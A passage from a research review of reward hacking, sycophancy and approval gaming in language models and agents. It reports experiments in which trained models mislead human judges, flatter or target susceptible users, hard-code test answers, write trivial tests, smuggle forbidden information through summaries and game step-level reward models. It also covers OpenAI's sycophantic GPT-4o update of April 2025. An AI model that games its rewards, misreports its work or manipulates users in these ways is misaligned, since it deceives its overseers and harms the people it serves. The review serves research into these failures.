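Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model in training and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model in training reason before choosing an answer and revised the reward model's instructions. In an ablation, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, as in the original run.

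| Run | Model | Access to the passage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 7B | Cut short for the model, missing for the reward model | About 50% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 8B | Cut short for the model, missing for the reward model | Little better than chance |
| Full rerun | Llama 3.1 8B | Complete for both | 72% |

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the full rerun, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52%. The comparison between the ablation and the full rerun is the cleanest result in the critique, because both use the same model and prompts. Training taught almost nothing about the questions until both models were given the passage, and then it made the answers much more accurate.

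The ablation is harder to interpret for reward hacking, which Chandna's team defines as rising reward combined with falling accuracy. The hacking had already disappeared in the ablation, even though the passage was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have contributed to its disappearance, but the team did not test them separately. In its summary, the team still attributes the original hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than the ablation supports.

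Wen's team counts it as reward hacking when the reward improves substantially but correctness does not. In the ablation, the reward rose while accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model may still have been hacking by this broader definition. The decline that disappeared had been only about two percentage points.

The rerun had no human judges, so its false positive rate is unknown. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive. If the judges' false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. Each wrong answer would still have been harder to catch.

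### The original authors' reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors regard the flaws in the reward models as an intrinsic part of the design. People with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates their situation. In a longer reply, the original authors called the experiment a "model organism", a deliberately built example of a problem. They added that they had not prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. They also argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts even if the leading ones have it.

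The comparison with hurried raters is partly reasonable, because most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so a judge with three minutes sees only parts of it. But that judge can still search for a quotation and find that it is missing, which the reward models could not do. The comparison also doesn't explain why the model in training should receive less than a tenth of the passage, since a rater's lack of time doesn't shorten the document given to the assistant.

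It also fits poorly with how the paper presented the work. Wen and colleagues described their pipeline as standard, in contrast to studies that provoke bad behaviour through unusual engineering. Readers needed to know about the missing passages to assess that description.

### What survives

The human results themselves are not in doubt. Evaluators who were paid to be accurate and had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. The models had learned to produce arguments that scored well with reward models that lacked the passage, and the same arguments then persuaded people who had the passage but no time to read all of it. This agrees with the theory of partly informed raters.

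The main criticism does not apply to the programs, because the two-test reward ran the code and needed no document. Chandna and colleagues did find that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that the model could write at most 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the judges found it hard to read. But they did not rerun this training, and the reward alone is enough to explain why a program would pass simple tests and fail the others. The training behind the programming result is therefore less open to doubt, although that result has the fewest judges and the weakest statistics. It is evidence about a sparse automatic check modelled on human habits, not about a reward model trained on people's preferences.

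So the experiment supports the claim that if an approver lacks the relevant evidence, they will reward persuasiveness, and what the model learns can mislead other people too. It does not establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Chandna's team accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubts only that this experiment measures how often models act on that incentive in standard pipelines. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with complete documents, a current model and human judges.

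*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the study by Wen's team the closest prior result to its own work and also relies on one of that study's side findings. Wen's team tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that the RLHF model did not internally represent its programs as wrong, in which case its activity would contain no sign of deception for a probe to detect.

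### Right answers that are hard to check

Judges can also become less accurate when the model has not been trained on approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements.

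Human judges could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. As training continued, the solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The judges became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

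More errors by judges don't by themselves show that a model has learned to please them. The solutions in this experiment became hard to read because nothing in the reward favoured clarity. This fits the control in Wen's experiment, where arguments that earned no reward left many judges unsure. Hard-to-read text can make people reject correct work as well as accept mistakes. The false positive rate is therefore better evidence of misleading persuasion than the overall error rate, but Kirchner's team reports only overall accuracy.

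The team then tried to restore legibility with a game between two models. A small verifier, with about a thousandth of the main model's compute, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The main model, called the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with incorrect ones when its role was "sneaky". After each round, the verifier trained on the latest misleading solutions.

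By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the solutions were correct more often. The method improved correctness about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Approval was useful here because the helpful prover could earn it only with a correct answer.

The sneaky prover's errors became more local and harder to see. One problem states that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then correctly multiplies by five and gets 75 for her father's age instead of 45. People's accuracy on such solutions declined each round. These data come from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice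 or fatigue may have affected the results.

In another variant, closer to RLHF, the team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The verifier had the evidence it needed, since it saw the whole problem and had been trained on true answers, but its ability was limited and the prover learned to exploit that. Retraining verifiers on the new errors generally made them take longer to fool, and up to a point larger verifiers became robust in fewer rounds. But in data from the same flawed pilot, people did not get significantly better at judging the resulting solutions.

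Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second "translator" model to turn the finished solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner's team had suggested this division, partly because pressuring a model to make its reasoning look convincing might encourage it to hide its intentions.

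### Too little time and too little evidence

A longer time limit, a smaller task or a tool that finds the relevant passage can help evaluators who are short of time judge better, but extra time doesn't help if they lack the evidence.

In Wen's question-answering study, the published figures reflect both the reward models' lack of evidence and the human judges' lack of time. The rerun, which restored the passage, shows how much missing evidence can matter during training. The effect of time is less clear. Neither Wen's team nor Kirchner's compared short time limits with long ones, so their results don't show how much better people would do without a limit.

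More recent studies suggest that giving evaluators more time would not solve the problem by itself. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate. People spent much longer on the most persuasive explanations, so haste alone can't explain their mistakes there.

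Judges without help may also lack the skill to find an error. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students assessed chatbots' answers to problems about digital logic circuits. On seven of the questions, no chatbot matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong answer as correct. This figure probably exaggerates how easily the students were fooled, because asking them which chatbot had produced the correct answer invited them to pick one.

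When people cannot verify an answer, they seem to judge it by its appearance. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant. A reward model trained on such judgements could easily learn to favour long answers with many references. But none of these recent studies trained a model on the judgements it collected, so they identify weaknesses that training could exploit without showing that it does.

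Extra evidence can also make evaluators less accurate if it is a summary written by an AI. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested several kinds of supporting information for people checking an AI's answers about research on animals. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no difference to accuracy. For answers that combined information from across a text, such as the main finding, support written by a language model made people accept more answers and judge them less accurately. The analysis was exploratory, but the likely reason, as in the disputed experiment, is that a short extract may leave out what a person needs to spot the mistake.

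## What happened in deployed assistants

Users of a commercial assistant usually have a personal interest in its answers, unlike the people who judged the replies in the experiments with hurried evaluators. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

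### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

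OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison criticized this post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

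That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training in which several reward signals score each reply. The signals cover such things as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

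Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The reweighting formula of Shapira and colleagues shows how testing changes separately can miss such a problem. In an invented example, the starting model is sycophantic 30% of the time, and the established rewards score sycophantic replies 0.5 points below the others. At β = 2, training lowers the rate to 14%. Two changes are then made, each adding 0.3 points to the score of sycophantic replies. With either change alone, the gap is −0.2 and training still lowers the rate, to 22%. With both, the gap is +0.1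 and training raises the rate to 34%.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Users in a small live trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable test and trial results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

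The live trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, which measure much the same kind of approval as the new reward. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they knew the company's written rules, which discourage sycophancy, and were not asking for help with their own lives.

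Outsiders could observe the change in ChatGPT's behaviour and its reversal, but they could not check the cause. In neither account did OpenAI report how much sycophancy increased, how much weight the thumbs ratings had, or whether a model trained without them behaved better. It called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an established part of training in the first account, but described the reward based on them as new in the second. These descriptions could both be true if it had previously used the ratings in another way. The episode is strong evidence that a major developer can release a badly sycophantic model after favourable user trials. The evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy is weaker, and rests on the judgement of the people with access to the training data.

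OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but it would also make reward depend on later effects, so a model could gain from influencing how people feel weeks later. Myopic training is meant to remove this incentive.

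### Ratings from users and ratings from annotators

Users have one clear advantage over hired annotators, who often have to guess what the user wanted. A user's thumbs-down is often useful, and OpenAI says it usually means that something went wrong.

In other respects, users' ratings are less reliable than annotators'. A developer can tell annotators to put truth before helpfulness, pay them to check facts, and drop careless annotators. It has much less control over users, who rate only when they choose to and usually without seeing an alternative reply. Users may also have a stake in the answer, as when they ask whether they were right to end a friendship.

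Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point to another difference between annotators and users, which is how much the model knows about them. It normally knows nothing about an annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a good deal during the conversation, and the assistant may also have a stored profile of that user. The difference is smaller when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's crowd workers did for HH-RLHF.

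Suppose that 2% of people rate encouragement to gamble 1 point above honest advice, and everyone else rates it 0.5 points below. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, encouragement scores 0.47 points lower on average (0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.47), so training discourages it. If the model can identify the 2% from the conversation, encouragement scores 1 point higher in those conversations, so training favours it there, however small the group is.

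### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to do this. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing paired comparisons.

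The team built four settings and first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage harmful habits such as gambling and drug use |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |
| Help with bookings | 2 | To report failed bookings as successful, or talk the user out of booking |
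| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The team saw similar increases in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The two settings with a single reply are strictly myopic, so their results are examples of one-step approval gaming. The other two are not, because the average rating over the whole conversation decided whether it counted as good, and training reinforced both replies. In the advice setting, a simulated user who took the risky action had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the first reply benefited from its effect on later ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is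 little evidence about whether longer horizons are safe.

The targeting experiment used the therapy setting, with one reply per conversation. Each simulated user came with a short background note, similar to a commercial assistant's memory. The note described susceptible users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example from the therapy setting, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wanted to sell medication from work to pay for more. The trained model called the plan "clever" and explained how to avoid being caught.

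In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes did not mention gullibility and differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to target the susceptible group even faster. In another variant, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

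Such a model is hard to detect with general tests. After training with 2% susceptible users, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the starting model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The team also had a second model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should travel.

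All ratings in these experiments came from simulated users, which the researchers deliberately designed to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show how training on such ratings affects an assistant, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen's team as evidence from real people, but that evidence is weaker than it looked in 2024 because of the missing passages in the experiment. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users.

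### What people approve of when the advice is about them

A live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested how real people rate flattering advice about their own affairs. In it, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable.

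People who talked to the approving version rated its replies about 9% higher, or 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the disapproving version rated theirs. They also trusted it 8 to 9% more, and their stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher. They felt about one point more "in the right". Both groups called their version objective or fair about equally often, so the people who were flattered did not seem to notice it.

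Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the comparison, which is that the experiment had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. It therefore measured a preference for approval over outright condemnation. A difference of 9% is fairly small for that comparison, though even a small difference can matter once training amplifies it. The difference might shrink or vanish if the alternative were a tactful reply that also considered the other person's side.

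Anthropic has studied the ratings that people give in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to look for conversations with Claude that could "disempower" users, meaning that they might come away with false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions that conflict with their values. In 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

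Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. More often, it endorsed what the user already thought, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of persecution. In most of these cases the distortion grew during the conversation, as the user asked for validation, received it and built on it. A model can produce this pattern without a long-term strategy, simply by agreeing in each reply.

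The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements in ways that showed actual harm, probably because users often expressed regret in these conversations. Similarly, in the shopping experiment in *RLHS*, approval fell only once customers discovered what they had bought.

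These ratings come from real users with real problems, but they provide only correlational evidence. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. People who look for validation may simply rate generously. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on these ratings could create a bad incentive, but they do not show that it made Claude worse. They also report a related weakness in a reward model, which sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two replies even though its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

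### How sycophantic leading assistants are now

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. When the models had no personal information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom of the range. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

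Earlier rates of siding with users were high for nearly all assistants. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Comparing them with the forum makes people look unusually strict, because the researchers selected only posts that the forum had condemned, but a rate near one half is still high.

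Anthropic's own tests suggest considerable improvement since then. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, according to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a summary of the company's figures. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing became slightly more common, so some of the reduction may be overcorrection. Anthropic also reports that the model could largely tell tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

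The newest models in the 14-model study, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so the study does not cover current leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The low rates show that a developer can build a capable assistant that rarely gives in to this kind of pressure, but they do not show that all the current leading models are this resistant.

A test without personal information can also understate what users experience. Many assistants now receive a profile of the user or parts of earlier conversations along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by adding one-paragraph profiles or conversations that ran to 32,000 tokens before the same messages.

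| Material added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile that matches the user | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
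| Conversation about science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). The technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. The users were synthetic and their profiles explicit, so the effect may be smaller in real products, where memories are sparse and messy.

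The simulated therapy clients also came with a personal note, but in that case the model learned during training which notes predicted a reward for bad advice. The 14-model study involved no training, and the same models behaved differently once they had the profile. Together, the results suggest that personal information can help a model learn during training which users are susceptible, and can also make an already trained model more agreeable.

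### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The effect of the profiles makes it harder to attribute a deployed assistant's sycophancy to its training on human ratings. Training may have taught the model to adapt to the user, but the product's designers decide whether the model sees a profile and where to put it.

Assistants are now trained with human ratings, example answers, automatic checks, and agent tasks where the reward comes only after many actions. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central, but that developers often add synthetic data generated from written principles. A habit learned in any of these stages could appear in an ordinary chat.

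AI judges can introduce sycophancy without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded it. Those for supportiveness, for example, penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". For each quality, the team trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite quality.

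For all 20 qualities, the copy trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The difference averaged 2.95 percentage points and was still growing when training ended after 1,000 steps. The researchers had selected these qualities because judges who applied them tended to favour sycophantic replies, and with randomly chosen qualities the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

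Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In Claude's ratings data, the share of conversations with disempowering potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from changes in who gave ratings and how willing people were to discuss personal problems. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about mistakes, and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample.

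The low rates in some recent models are also ambiguous. If human feedback is still central to their training, it evidently does not have to make an assistant sycophantic. But the ratings may still encourage agreement while other rewards counteract that effect, as OpenAI believes its primary reward signal did before the April update.

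## Experiments on agents rewarded step by step

Chat assistants provide only indirect evidence about agents. Direct evidence would come from an agent that carries out a task in several actions, is rewarded for each action only according to the approval that action receives, and learns to win more approval without doing better work. Few experiments come close to this. In the experiments below, the approval during training came from language models, formulas or trained reward models, never from a person. The closest substitute for a human overseer was a reward model trained on people's labels of steps in mathematical solutions. The tasks were also much simpler than the work of commercial agents, and included short programming exercises, a text game and a grid of sixteen squares.

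One likely reason for the shortage is that developers have had little cause to train agents this way. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, because they expected it to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning and thought developers could still detect and patch most hacks.

### Writing tests and then a program

The MONA team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on 649 simple programming problems. In its first action, the agent wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scored these tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they would catch a faulty program. In its second action, the agent was given the problem and its own tests and wrote the program. Its reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for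 length. The team treats the score for the tests as approval, because good tests help only indirectly with the real goal of a correct program. It measured progress towards that goal with separate, thorough tests that were not used in training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores. The only difference was that, when rewarding the agent for its tests, ordinary training also counted the later reward for the program. That later reward had ten times the weight of the judge's score, so the agent could gain much more from writing tests that were easy to pass than from writing tests that the judge scored highly.

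For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents mainly learned to make fewer mistakes, though the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and empty inputs, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of one test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Over ten runs with each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward but did worse on the separate tests.

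This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about how often agents would hack in practice. Farquhar and colleagues designed the environment to invite this hack. They also told the model it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution", because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training. They also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no learned collusion for MONA to prevent.

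The judge's blind spot did little harm under myopic training, although approval probably gave the agent a weak incentive to choose trivial tests, which are easier to get right. In the capitalization example, the MONA agent lost some of its score because one of its whole-sentence tests had a wrong expected output. If the judge had clearly scored short, simple tests higher, myopic training would have rewarded them too, even if they did not improve the program.

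### The hack that MONA does not prevent

In the same environment, an agent can also cheat entirely within its second action. It sees the tests, so it can write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues give this as an example of a fault that MONA does not prevent. The reward for hard-coding arrives immediately, so ignoring later rewards does not remove the incentive.

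The length penalty discourages hard-coding somewhat, since each character lowers the score by 0.002. For example, if an honest program takes 150 characters and a list of ten hard-coded answers takes 400, the list passes every test and scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An honest program that passes eight tests scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but one that passes only four scores 0.1. With these invented lengths, training favours hard-coding whenever the honest program would fail more than half of the tests, so the incentive is strongest on problems the agent cannot solve. The ordinary agent's constant was a shorter form of hard-coding, because one answer is enough when all ten tests are identical.

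The MONA agent cannot have relied on hard-coding often, because memorized answers would have failed the separate tests. A person reading such a program would also quickly notice the trick, which fits the team's argument that single-step hacks are often easier to detect. Hard-coding exploits an automatic reward and does not need anyone's approval, so the example shows that single-step hacks remain possible under MONA, but not that an agent would learn to fool an overseer.

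### Approval computed from outcomes

Another MONA environment comes closer to gaming approval. The agent summarizes a loan application, is supposed to leave out one fact that it should not use, and then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. The team built the data so that using the forbidden fact would raise the reward. Ordinary training taught the agent to convey that fact indirectly through the summary, but MONA did not.

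To test how much this hack depended on coordination between the two actions, the team gave the summaries to a copy of the model without this training and let it make the decisions. Early on, the trained agent had only a small advantage over the copy, so the summary alone accounted for most of the hack's success. Later, the agent found a better version that relied more on its own second action. Under ordinary training, the agent therefore first learned the version that needed little coordination, perhaps because there was less to discover. This result comes from a single environment, but it suggests that single-step hacks may appear earlier in training than multi-step ones.

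In a further experiment, the team kept the training myopic but changed the source of approval. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent no longer had any reason to coordinate with its own later action, but the hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The result can also be read as one-step approval gaming, because the agent in training took only one action and that action received undeserved approval.

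This result supports MONA's rule that approval must not depend on an action's consequences. But an overseer who only predicts those consequences can still bring the problem back by asking a better forecaster for help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent would earn it improperly. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

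### A gridworld with learned approval

The team's third environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, which a camera then detects, ending the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Approval came from a formula that gave the exact value of each position for an agent that behaves as intended. MONA prevented the hack and also removed it from an agent that had it at the start of training.

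When the team added random errors to the approval formula, the team could still find a training horizon that gave good performance without hacking. But very noisy approval was worse at preventing hacking than no approval at all.

Real overseers have no such formula, so Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with learned approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of the hack. Approval was the difference between the two. The table compares the best run with the original results, taken from data the MONA team had released.

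| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed at the task. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance of learning to block a camera first. Heath makes the same point and asks whether the classifiers restrained the agent or were too weak to teach it anything. Most settings also had only one run.

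The classifiers had another advantage over a real overseer who faces an unfamiliar trick, because their training data included labeled examples of the hack. The experiment also provides little evidence about one-step approval gaming, because the agent had so little training that it was unlikely to find moves the classifiers overrated.

### Reward models that score each step of a solution

Research on mathematical reasoning gives a better idea of what happens when training optimizes hard against a learned approval signal. It often uses step-level reward models, which score each step of a written solution. Most of these experiments combine the scores across a solution, so the training is not myopic, but several of the resulting hacks need only one step.

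In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematical problems. Their reward model was fitted to PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled whether individual solution steps were correct. In one version, each solution step received credit for its own score plus all later scores, and training collapsed after 25 training steps. The reward model gave high scores to passages of general thinking about a problem, and the model learned to produce those without solving anything. Adding up the scores made this bias much more harmful. Myopic training would remove the adding up, but each such passage would still score highly.

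The team got better results when it based the credit for each step on the lowest score from that step onward. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters then averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when it was trained on correct final answers. But at about training step 270, its reward rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The team saw this kind of hacking in every experiment that used only the reward model.

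In these cases, the models replied with text such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it rated each step without access to later steps, which would have shown that no solution followed. A MONA overseer also judges an action without seeing what comes next, but it should do better here because it has to consider whether the action helps with the task, and a birthday greeting obviously does not.

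In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using two public reward models, which failed in different ways. With the one that checks for the first wrong step, the trained model's reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to 0%. It had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake to penalize.

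The other reward model estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, which is closer to the forecast that MONA requires. Training raised the score it gave from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the accuracy of the solutions never exceeded 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the trained model's solutions to a separate set of problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model before training had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

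These accuracy figures probably make the reward models look worse than they would with a more capable student. The student was so small that it had little chance of solving competition problems, so it could seldom raise its score that way. The experiment still shows that it could earn nearly perfect scores without solving them.

Some hacks exploit the way a developer counts steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward in some runs was the share of steps that a reward model judged correct, and models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 75%. Splitting each correct step into five raises the score to 15 out of 16, or 94%, without fixing the mistake. Under another rule, models put the entire solution into a single step to score one out of one. MONA relies on designers to choose steps that an overseer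 can evaluate, so it could fail in a similar way if the agent can decide where steps begin and end.

Step-level rewards can still be useful. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues provided correct answers for a tenth of their problems and used the reward model alone for the rest. Training remained stable in their main comparison, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached an average of 53.3%. In a separate run with a different model, training collapsed again when they doubled the weight of the step-level rewards, even though the correct answers were still available. *ScalePRM* reports that a reward model trained on synthetic checks of solutions produced better results on competition mathematics than rewards based on true answers.

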